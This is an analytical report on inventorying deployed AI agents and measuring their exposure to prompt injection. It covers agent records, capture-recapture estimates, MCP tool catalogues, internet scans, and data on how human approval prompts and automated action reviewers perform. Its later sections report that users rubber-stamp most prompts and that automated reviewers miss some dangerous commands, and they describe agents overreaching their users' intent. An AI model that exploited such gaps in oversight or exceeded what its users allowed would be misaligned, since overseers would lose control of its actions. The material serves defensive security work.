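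Two records with the same account should be merged only if their configuration and environment also match, since different agents may share an account. OpenAI describes an agent's identity as a combination of its software, the runtime that carries out the work, the task and often the client and session. The software and runtime are the useful parts for matching records, because task and session identifiers change with every job.

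Most of the remaining cases can be decided from the definition of a deployed agent. A coding agent on forty developers' laptops counts as forty agents, because each copy runs in its own environment with that developer's credentials. If a cloud service starts forty identical copies of the support agent on a busy day, they count as one agent, because they share one environment and one account. A test version and a production version count as two, even if their instructions are identical.

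### The record for one agent

Software companies use a *bill of materials* to list the components inside a program, so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar document for agents, which records what an agent may do as well as what it contains. The document has ten groups of fields. The entries in the last column are invented for agent A1, the support agent in the fleet of eight.

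| Field group | What it records | Entry for A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment | Head of support; answers customers; production |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting | Commercial model, hosted by its provider |
| Prompt policy | Fingerprints of the instructions, change control, trusted inputs | Customers' emails are untrusted |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Edit ticket; send reply; delete ticket |
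| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention | Order records; notes kept for 30 days |
| Orchestration | Step limits; code, browser and network access; sandbox | No shell and no browser |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approval gates, emergency stop | Manager approves deletions |
| Links between agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust | Invoice agent reads its tickets |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and memory writes | Tool calls only, for 90 days |
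| Provenance | Who or what made the record, and when | Platform registry, 1 December |

The schema also has fields for a credential's scope, storage and rotation. It stores a fingerprint of the agent's instructions instead of the text, so a reviewer can notice a change without reading anything confidential.

These fields provide most of the information needed for the exposure counts. The prompt-policy and data fields show whether A1 is outside-fed, and the tools and approval-gate fields show that two of its three write tools have no approval gate. To count credential reach, the inventory must also record the account behind each credential.

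The schema lets an owner mark a field as unknown, which is better than forcing a guess. An organisation can count each unknown first as "no" and then as "yes", and publish both results, because the first count alone could make a poorly documented fleet look safer than it is. If 60 agents are certainly in the overlap and 12 more might be, the overlap count is between 60 and 72.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the schema for 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants, document-search agents and systems of several agents. All 13 records passed the schema's automatic checks, and on average each of the three kinds had more than 75% of its fields filled. Seven of the 13 combined a high level of autonomy with powerful tools. Their audit scores, which measure whether an investigator could reconstruct what happened after an incident, were low. The coding agents did best, with an average of 34.6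 out of 100. (The schema also produces a risk score, which is a separate matter from the counts.)

The trial shows that one format can describe quite different agents. It is weaker evidence of how hard the form is to fill in within a company, because the trial's agents were published programs with public documentation. A company would have to find out what the key on a particular server permits, and the person who created that key may have left.

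### Detecting changes

A structured record also lets software compare two versions of an agent. To test this, Dutta and Moharir planted up to three random changes in each of the 13 records, such as a new tool, a broader permission, a missing approval gate or a disabled log. Their program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

This was an easy test because the researchers made the changes directly in the records. The program had to compare two documents with the same fields and report the differences. In a company, someone may give a running agent a new tool and forget to update its record. Both versions of the record would then be identical, and the program would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their approach depends on accurate declarations, and describe the result as complete recall for changes represented in the schema.

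A harder test would make the 33 changes in running agents without telling their owners, then measure how many reached the records within a week. That would test the whole process, including the platform exports and scans meant to keep the records accurate. The comparison program is still useful. If the deployment process generates each record from the live configuration, the program can block a release that adds a write tool until somebody has reviewed it.

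### Counting on one platform

Microsoft's Copilot Studio post lists ten common misconfigurations and names 17 ready-made queries that an administrator can run in the company's Defender security product to find the affected agents.

Several of the queries help with exposure counts. One finds agents that require no authentication, which are outside-fed if the public can reach them. Two others find agents that can email external mailboxes or let the model choose the recipient. In both cases, the email tool is a write tool unless it is gated. Further queries find agents that run on their maker's login or have keys written into their settings, and these are worth checking for shared credentials. The query for MCP tools lists tools to check, since a configured tool may be read-only.

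The administrator has to merge the query results by agent before counting agents, just as with records from different sources, because one agent can appear in several results. Microsoft describes a help-desk agent that a support worker has connected to a customer database through MCP, with authentication turned off because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems, so adding up the query results would count it several times.

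The queries don't identify agents that read outsiders' documents or web pages, or check whether a write tool has a gate. An agent that requires a login, reads customers' complaints and edits their accounts without approval belongs in the overlap count, but it might not appear in any of the 17 results. An agent without written instructions does appear, though the lack of instructions doesn't affect whether it belongs in the count. The queries were designed to find particular mistakes, and an agent can be highly exposed without any of them. Microsoft says it sees such mistakes repeatedly in real environments but gives no figures.

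### Estimating how many agents are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of agents from two lists of them.

Suppose identity logs reveal 120 agents, configuration scans reveal 90, and 60 appear in both. The merged list contains 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 agents. The identity logs include 60 of the 90 agents that the scans found, or two thirds. If they also include two thirds of the whole fleet, then 120 is two thirds of the total:

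$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{60} = 180,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists and $m$ is the number of agents in both. About 30 agents are missing, and inventory coverage is roughly 150/180, or 83%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 160 to 200 for the total, so the number missing could be anywhere from 10 to 50.

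The main assumption is independence, meaning that an agent's presence in one source doesn't make it more or less likely to be in the other. Let $u$ be the number of agents missing from both lists. Among the 120 agents in the identity logs, the scans found 60 and missed 60, so the odds of being found were 1 to 1. Among the agents not in the logs, the scans found 30 and missed $u$, so the odds were 30 to $u$. If $\theta$ is the first odds divided by the second, then

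$$u = 30\,\theta.$$

Independence means $\theta = 1$, which gives the 30 missing agents. If the odds of a scan finding an agent are three times as high when the agent is in the logs, then $\theta = 3$, 90 agents are missing and the fleet has 240. If the odds are half as high, 15 are missing. An organisation can't calculate $\theta$ from the two lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of agents missing from both. It has to judge $\theta$ from how the sources work.

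The estimate will often be too low because the two sources tend to miss the same agents. An engineering team is likely to give its agent a service account and keep the configuration in the company's repository, so both sources find it. An agent that a marketing employee set up on a vendor's website with a personal login is likely to appear in neither. If 100 such agents were beyond the reach of both sources, the calculation would still give 180 when the true total was 280.

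In the extreme case, one list is derived from the other. If someone compiled a registry of 90 agents from identity logs that list 120, all 90 would be in both, and the formula would give 120 × 90/90 = 120. This result would suggest that the logs had missed no agents, even though the registry had added no information.

The estimate is too high when each source tends to find different types of agent. Suppose an organisation has 100 agents on servers and 100 on laptops. Identity logs show 90 of the server agents and 20 of the laptop agents, while scans find 20 of the server agents and 90 of the laptop agents. If the sources are independent within each group, 18 agents from each group are on both lists. Combining the groups gives an estimate of 110 × 110/36, or about 336 agents, instead of the actual 200. Calculating each group separately gives the correct 90 × 20/18 = 100 for both. Dividing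 the fleet by type before using the formula therefore makes sense, provided both sources can detect agents of every type.

Mistakes in the records also distort the result. If the team in the original example fails to recognise 10 of the 60 matches, the estimated total rises from 180 to 216. The merged list grows only from 150 to 160, because of the ten duplicates, so the number of agents apparently missing rises from 30 to 56. Dead configuration files also inflate the estimate. If 15 of the 30 agents found only by the scans no longer exist, the correct estimate is 120 × 75/60 = 150, with 135 found and 15 missing. Both lists should also cover the same period, or an agent that started in between will look like one that a source missed.

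A random spot check avoids much of the problem with independence. The security team could choose 20 teams at random and go through their tools, accounts and subscriptions with them, without looking at the inventory first. If it finds 40 agents and 30 are on the merged list, coverage is about 75%, and the fleet probably has about 200 agents instead of 180. This works even if the list favours certain kinds of agent, because the teams are chosen at random. The margin of error is wide with only 40 agents, and true coverage could be lower because people may forget some.

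None of these methods shows what the missing agents can do. Suppose 60 of the 150 known agents are in the overlap and another 30 agents are missing from the inventory. Applying the same proportion to all 180 agents would put 72 in the overlap, but this assumes that the missing agents resemble the known ones. Unregistered agents probably went through less review and may have fewer gates. The safe statement is that between 60 and 90 agents are in the overlap.

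A missing agent can also change how known agents should be counted. In the fleet of eight, the marketing agent A7 was outside the credential-reach count because it alone used credential K5. If the company found a ninth agent that used K5, read customers' messages and had an ungated write tool, the overlap count would rise by one, but the credential-reach count would rise by two because it would now include A7 as well.

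### Keeping the inventory current

An agent's exposure can change while its own configuration stays the same. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write action to a connector that only reads today, and advises organisations to keep the new action blocked until its owner has reviewed it. This matters most for public MCP servers, whose tools the organisation doesn't control. A recount has to fetch the current tool list from each running server and compare it with the record, because comparing this month's configuration file with last month's may not reveal the change.

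One of the Copilot Studio queries finds agents whose owner's account is disabled, but it misses an agent whose owner has moved to another department and forgotten about it, because that person's account is still active. Saviynt's product director tells SC Media that each agent should have someone lined up to take over if its owner leaves. Asking every owner once or twice a year to confirm that they still run the agent would catch most of the agents the query misses, since a missing reply is also a useful warning.

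Short-lived agents are harder to count. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may start sub-agents in ways operators can't always see. If an agent starts hundreds of sub-agents from the same template, with the same tools and credentials in the same environment, the template counts as one deployed agent. Sometimes the parent chooses each sub-agent's settings as it works, so there is no fixed template. In that case, the practical solution is to treat the sub-agents as part of the parent and record every tool and credential the parent can pass to them.

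A count taken on a single day will miss most agents that exist only briefly. If an agent runs for two days at a random point in a 30-day month, the count has about a 7% chance of including it. Logs that cover the whole month are much more likely to include it. The inventory should separately count agents running on the chosen day and agents that ran at any time during the month. The single-day count is better for following a trend, and the monthly count is better for finding agents that the list has missed.

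The right interval between recounts depends on how quickly the fleet changes. The official guidance says only "periodically". SC Media reports that traditional access reviews happen every three or six months, which can leave excessive permissions in place for months. An organisation can measure its rate of change by checking a sample of records after one month. If 5% are out of date, and changes continue at that rate, about 14% will be out of date after three months and 26% after six.

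At that rate, a quarterly recount would be too slow to support decisions about individual agents, though it might be enough to track a yearly trend. Platform registries, logs and scans take little effort to compare automatically, so a company could compare them every week and do interviews and random spot checks once or twice a year. OpenAI also recommends reviewing an agent whenever it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new execution environment. A weekly comparison can catch such changes when nobody reports them.

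## Evidence from public tool catalogues and internet scans

An organisation with a good inventory can count its own exposed agents, but companies don't publish their inventories, so outsiders can't count exposed agents in general. Researchers have instead used the tools that developers publish to estimate how many can read strangers' text, change something or send data out. Online catalogues list thousands of MCP servers and describe what their tools do, and anyone on the internet can contact some of those servers directly. The researchers' headline figures range from 8.7% to 98%, largely because some counted single tools and others counted whole products.

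### What developers publish and download

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute classified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. Most of the servers came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest came from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein started with 73,338 candidates, removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that weren't MCP servers, and kept only servers whose documentation described their tools.

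The same model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, such as concert listings. Reasoning tools analyse or plan, and include calculators and notepads. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending cryptocurrency or clicking through a website. About 51% of the tools were perception tools, 13% were reasoning tools and 36% were action tools.

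In Stein's scheme, an action tool is roughly a write tool, but live internet search counts as perception, and running code counts as an action even in a sealed sandbox.

Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked the model's sorting on random samples. They classified each item without seeing the model's answer, which is a harder test than asking whether the answer looks acceptable. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

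Mistakes at this rate matter less for totals than for single tools, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in a total. Suppose the model misses 10% of action tools and mislabels 10% of other tools as action tools. A true action share of 32.5% would then appear as 36%, which is close enough for most purposes. But one such label is not enough to decide whether a particular agent needs a gate.

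Many public projects have hardly any users, so Stein weighted the tools by downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard package libraries for JavaScript and Python. By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

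Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. A download typically happens when somebody adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A team that rebuilds its machine every night could download a server thirty times a month for one agent, while another agent might install the server once and call its tools ten thousand times. Remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude need no download. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, about one in five, to download figures, and warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies use in routine production.

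Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose people install a browser-control server 1,000 times, and 15 of its 20 tools are action tools. That adds 15,000 action uses and 5,000 others. If people also install a search server with a single perception tool 10,000 times, that adds 10,000 perception uses. Action tools would then account for half of all counted uses, even though the search server had ten times as many installations.

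Random labelling errors can't explain the rise, because they would make it look smaller than it was. With the 10% error rates above, a measured rise from 27% to 65% would correspond to a true rise from about 21% to 69%. The counting rule is a bigger concern, because browser-control servers tend to have many tools and became popular during the period. The shift towards action tools is probably real, but 65% is a weak estimate of how often agents change things, and it doesn't measure how many agents are able to change things.

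Growth in one type of tool can also mislead unless it is compared with growth in all tools. Stein found 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that developers turned to payments in particular.

### Running the tools

Stein's classes depend on what developers wrote about their tools. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, ran the tools as well. They collected 1,360 servers packaged so that one command can install and start them, connected to each server and asked for its tool list. This gave them 12,230 tools, which they checked for three abilities:

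- *external ingestion*, or fetching text from places where an attacker could have written it;
- *private access*, or reading sensitive files, messages or other personal data;
- *network sending*, or passing arbitrary text to an outside address.

These abilities closely match Willison's trifecta, and the researchers chose them because an attack can chain one tool of each kind. Like the trifecta, they don't cover harm without data theft, such as deleting support tickets.

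In the first stage, a language model read the descriptions of all the tools on a server and flagged those that seemed to have at least one of the abilities. Three people reviewed its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools, 46% of the total.

The second stage tested whether those tools worked as described. The researchers had Cursor, a coding application with a built-in agent, use each tool. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and marked text so that the logs would show what the tool had read or sent. A model examined the logs, and three people again reviewed its conclusions. Of the original 12,230 tools, 1,062 (8.7%) passed.

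Zhao and colleagues measured the model's accuracy against the reviewers' final decisions. *Precision* is the share of the model's flags that were correct, and *recall* is the share of tools with a given ability that the model flagged.

| What the model examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 85.5% | 98.0% |
| Logs of running tools | 95.1% | 98.8% |

These figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before deciding and may have accepted some mistakes they wouldn't have made on their own. Stein's checkers saw neither beforehand, which may partly explain why they agreed with their model less often.

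False alarms probably explain only a small part of the drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062. If 14.5% of the flags were wrong, in line with the precision figure, they would account for about 820 of the 4,604 tools that dropped out.

Many of the others couldn't be tested properly. The researchers couldn't get the outside access tokens that about 30% of the servers needed, for example because signing up required a credit card or a company account. Some servers needed a database or other complex software, and several didn't run reliably even when correctly set up. An email tool that couldn't send anything in the test because it had no email account can still send email at a company that has one.

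The 8.7% is therefore a lower bound for this collection of servers. Based on the descriptions, the figure would be 40% to 46%, depending on whether the 5,666 already exclude the false alarms that the reviewers caught. Zhao and colleagues confirmed at least one tool with one of the three abilities on 370 of the 1,360 servers, or 27.2%, but the true share is probably well above that for the same reason.

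An organisation could sort its own tools in the same two stages. Suppose it has 1,000 tools, and 400 of them have at least one of the abilities. At the accuracy in the table, a model reading the descriptions would flag about 458 tools, including 392 of the 400. Zhao and colleagues took an average of 21 seconds to check each tool's description by hand, so reviewing the 458 would take less than three hours. The organisation could then run doubtful tools in a test account, which would be easier for it than for the researchers because it already has the tokens.

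Eight tools would still be missed, and more might be if the descriptions are poor. Developers write a public tool's description for strangers, but an internal tool may have just one line that only the team that built it can understand.

### Servers that anyone can contact

A catalogue entry doesn't show whether anybody is running the server. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla searched for servers that were running and reachable over the internet in July 2026. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package libraries, MCP directories, public logs of website certificates and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept those that answered correctly. Four scans over ten days found 640 different servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them.

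Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access that can later be withdrawn. Some of these relied on fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all 380 were open to everyone. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools required no credential, there were 106 out of 464 (23%).

Padilla's selection of servers also pushes the 91.8% up. The program set aside any address that returned a login error, which a server with properly configured OAuth is likely to do. Of the 640 servers that answered correctly, 226 went untested because they rejected the later messages, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. If all 226 used OAuth, the share without it would fall to 59%.

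Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions indicated that they could run shell commands without any login. A stranger can use such a tool directly, without fooling an agent first, so this weakness in the server would matter even if no agent ever connected to it.

If a company keeps project notes on an MCP server that accepts changes from anyone who finds the address, every agent that reads those notes is exposed to outside content, even if the company believes that only its staff write them. A server's login settings are therefore worth checking before recording it as an internal source.

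Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) didn't answer three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived set-ups, such as test versions that developers take down and laptops that go offline. But the scanner may have missed some of the 193 while they were still running, because its success at confirming servers seems to have varied between scans. It confirmed 140 servers on 18 July and 464 on 21 July, although it tried only 13% more addresses.

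The 640 servers are also a small part of the total. In May 2026, the scanning company Censys detected about 21,000 public MCP endpoints. A capture-recapture estimate from Padilla's last two scans would be only about 507, because both scans searched the same places. None of these figures includes servers that run on the same machine as the agent. Those can't be reached from outside, and Padilla thinks they may be the majority.

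*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) analysed the code of 15,452 MCP server projects for coding flaws, which are a different problem from missing logins. It looked for places where a requester's input could reach a dangerous operation without adequate checks, and where untrusted or sensitive data could end up in a tool's output. Manual review confirmed 118 such paths in 87 servers (0.6% of the projects). The program used for the analysis had found 30 of 32 known flaws in a trial, but it may well have missed more in thousands of unfamiliar projects.

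Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be far below the 27.2% of servers on which Zhao and colleagues confirmed a tool that ingests outside content, accesses private data or sends data out. Most of those tools presumably work as their developers intended, so fixing every coding flaw would remove little of the exposure.

### From tools to agents

The nearest public figure for whole agents, rather than their tools and servers, comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026). The paper assessed 100 agent products in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and customer-facing agents. It found the trifecta in 98% of them, including every product in eight of the ten classes.

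The assessors relied on public evidence, such as vendors' documentation and published security research. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, they scored each product on its documented default settings, so a protection that the customer has to switch on didn't improve the score. This is a reasonable way to compare products as sold, but it can't measure how exposed any particular customer's agent is.

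Neelou and colleagues chose the products for their market relevance and to cover every class, so the 98% describes a selected list. The figure also depends on what counts as the third part of the trifecta. Their report describes it as the ability to execute tools. That is close to the definition of an agent, so a figure near 100% is almost inevitable. The method page instead requires a default channel for sending data outside, which is much closer to Willison's rule.

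The report is also inconsistent about the result. It says some conversational agents have lower risk scores because they lack one part of the trifecta, but it counts every product in the conversational class as having all three.

The authors also have a commercial interest, since all three work for Adversa AI, which sells security testing and protection for agents. Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls the assessment "independent", but Adversa led the project, with contributions from people at Cisco, NIST and other organisations. The press release also claims that 98% of the products "ship critically vulnerable out of the box", which confuses exposure with vulnerability.

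Despite these problems, a very high figure for products is plausible, and it doesn't conflict with the low figures for tools.

| What the researchers counted | Feature | Share with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 177,436 tools | Changes something | 36% |
| 19,388 servers | At least one tool that changes something | 58% |
| 12,230 tools | At least one of ingestion, private access and sending, confirmed by running | 8.7% |
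| 1,360 servers | At least one such tool | 27.2% |
| 12,230 tools | All three abilities in one tool, confirmed by running | 0.02% |
| 100 agent products | All three parts of the trifecta | 98% |

Only two of the 12,230 tools had all three abilities by themselves. One of them runs arbitrary commands, so it can fetch a web page, read a file and send the file's contents elsewhere. Most agents don't need such a tool to have all three abilities, because they can combine several ordinary ones.

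If a share $p$ of all tools has some feature, and an agent has $k$ tools picked at random, the chance that at least one of them has the feature is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 4.0% of tools could take in outside text, 3.3% could read private data and 1.6% could send data out. Extending the formula to all three abilities gives an agent with 10 randomly chosen tools about a 1.4% chance of having all three, and an agent with 50 about a 38% chance. These estimates are low because they count only the abilities the researchers could confirm.

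Real agents need far fewer tools to complete the trifecta than random selection would suggest, because organisations choose tools to suit a job. A support agent can complete it with just three, because its job requires reading messages, looking up orders and sending replies.

The same effect is weaker for servers, 58% of which had at least one action tool. Stein found an average of about nine tools per server, and if developers had distributed action tools at random, about 98% of servers that size would have at least one. The actual share was lower because many servers specialise in retrieving data and have no action tools. But an agent can connect to several servers, and with three chosen at random, it would have an action tool about 92% of the time.

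Combining tools also magnifies classification errors. If a classifier wrongly labels 5% of harmless tools as write tools, an agent with 20 harmless tools has a 64% chance of appearing to have at least one write tool. Conversely, if an agent has only one write tool and the classifier misses it, the agent will appear to have none. A person should therefore check the labels whenever an agent's inclusion in the overlap count depends on a single tool.

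### What public data leave out

Suppose a shop connects its support agent to a public MCP server that can issue refunds. The catalogue describes the refund tool, and the download figures show that people install the server. Neither source shows whether the shop's account limits refunds to £50 or £50,000, or whether the payment system sends large refunds to a manager for approval. They also don't show that the agent reads customers' emails.

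Outside feeds are particularly hard to recognise from a tool's description. Zhao and colleagues classify a tool that reads local files as private access. This is sensible for a public catalogue, but the description can't show whether outsiders wrote any of a given company's files.

Public catalogues also omit the tools that companies build for themselves. Stein calls the results a lower bound for this reason, and notes that tools for higher-stakes work may be private. A payroll department's own tool for changing salaries is unlikely to appear on GitHub, though it may matter more than any of the public tools the company uses.

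Gates are hard to verify from outside, even when vendors describe them. Neelou and colleagues report that only 17% of the credit they gave products for defences rested on published research, code that outsiders could inspect or documented compliance. Customers can also add gates, such as a limit in the payment system, that no product assessment will include, and they can remove protections. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score a product twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it.

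Public data don't support even a rough estimate of credential sharing. A scan can show that a server requires a token, but not how many agents hold that token or what else it gives access to. A server with well-configured OAuth would pass Padilla's check even if twenty of a company's agents logged in to it through the same account.

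## Evidence from inside organisations: usage records and surveys

Model providers' records of how customers' agents behave can fill some of the gaps in the public catalogues, and a company's staff can fill more. These sources are hard to use for exposure counts, which need numbers of agents, because providers' records mostly count actions and surveys mostly count companies.

### A million tool calls

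Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, which lets other firms' software use its Claude models. The researchers couldn't read the calls for privacy reasons, so Claude classified each one using the instructions and conversation that led to it.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

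Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' comments has text from people in its context, but none of them is supervising it. Anthropic can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

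Even a perfect classification wouldn't show how many write tools have an approval gate. A person who gives an agent a task and reads the result ten minutes later is in the loop, but the agent has already made its changes. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard even if they still let the agent edit every support ticket in the company.

The 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible, not the share of agents that could make such calls. If every agent in the sample had an email tool and used it once in 125 calls, the irreversible share would still be 0.8%. The other 99.2% of calls aren't all harmless. For example, staff can reopen a complaint that a manipulated agent has closed, but only if somebody notices.

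People were also involved less often in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

### From calls to agents

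Suppose a company has one supervised agent that makes 9,000 calls a month and nine unsupervised agents that make 100 each. Then 91% of the 9,900 calls are supervised, but only 10% of the agents are.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their sample over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so it can't simply regroup the sample by agent.

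The size of the distortion depends on how busy the two kinds of agent are. If supervised agents make $r$ times as many calls on average as unsupervised ones, and a share $q$ of all calls is supervised, then the share of agents that are supervised is

$$p = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}.$$

In the example, $r = 90$ and $q = 0.91$, which gives the correct 10%. Here is what the formula gives for Anthropic's 73%:

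| Average calls by a supervised agent, compared with an unsupervised one | Share of agents supervised |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 96% |
| The same number | 73% |
| Ten times as many | 21% |
| Ninety times as many | 3% |

It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. The share of supervised agents may be below 73%, because coding agents make many calls and often have a developer beside them. But it could also be above 73%, because complex tasks take many calls too and have less human involvement.

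An agent's share of AI use can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by users or by output. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex alongside its chatbot ChatGPT. Over 28 days up to June 2026, 17.3% of active users on business accounts used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the two products' output. The average Codex user must therefore have got roughly ten times as much text from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT.

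A product's name is also not enough to tell whether it is an agent. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% for Codex. A company that listed only its Codex installations would miss chatbots that can also act.

An organisation can avoid the weighting problem if its records identify the agent behind each call. It can then group the calls by agent and count each agent once. If it has only a sample of calls, it can weight each call by one divided by the total number of calls that agent made. In the example above, the weights for the supervised agent's 9,000 calls add up to 1 and those for the other agents' 900 calls add up to 9, so each agent counts equally.

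Weighting a log of tool calls cannot account for agents that made no calls. *The Agentic Pulse*, which covers agents that the security vendor Token Security found at its customers, reports that 65.4% of chatbots with access to company systems had never been used. Their access remained active, but they would not appear in such a log.

### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it can learn more about supervision from those records. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions.

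Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, but when a write alarms the user, interrupting can only prevent later writes. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take less than one second.

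More recent figures suggest that permission prompts stop very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Users also write standing rules that let some commands skip the prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. If those are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one this broad. If they are percentages of the rule-writers, about a quarter of active users have done so. Even without a standing rule, one approval can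 cover more than one action, since Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

A 97% approval rate could reflect either careful review or clicking without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Testing whether reviewers catch dangerous requests requires planting some. Anthropic did this in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused a clearly dangerous command. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that repetition tires reviewers.

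The testers worked in an artificial environment, where wrecking a database would not have hurt them, so people may catch more dangerous commands when working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. Still, real users would catch most dangerous commands only if the testers were very unrepresentative of them.

Developers' own accounts are somewhat more encouraging. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three quarters (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which matter most for exposure. But a third said they had become less careful over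 time, and the true share may be higher because people seldom overstate their own carelessness. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so the respondents may also be unusually interested in the subject.

Part of the problem is that most approval prompts in production show a single line of raw command text, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reviews the designs in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Weak review by users was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper examines. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because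 people don't file reports when a prompt works.

Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't seem to solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and those who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for permission, so people still got prompts, and they then approved most of the actions that overreached.

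### When a model does the approving

Many agents no longer ask a person to approve their actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second model checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three led to a question for the user.

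Such a reviewer meets the basic definition of a gate because the actions it blocks don't run. Anthropic's version is also somewhat independent, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach it directly.

The automatic check lets some dangerous actions through. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of this kind, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

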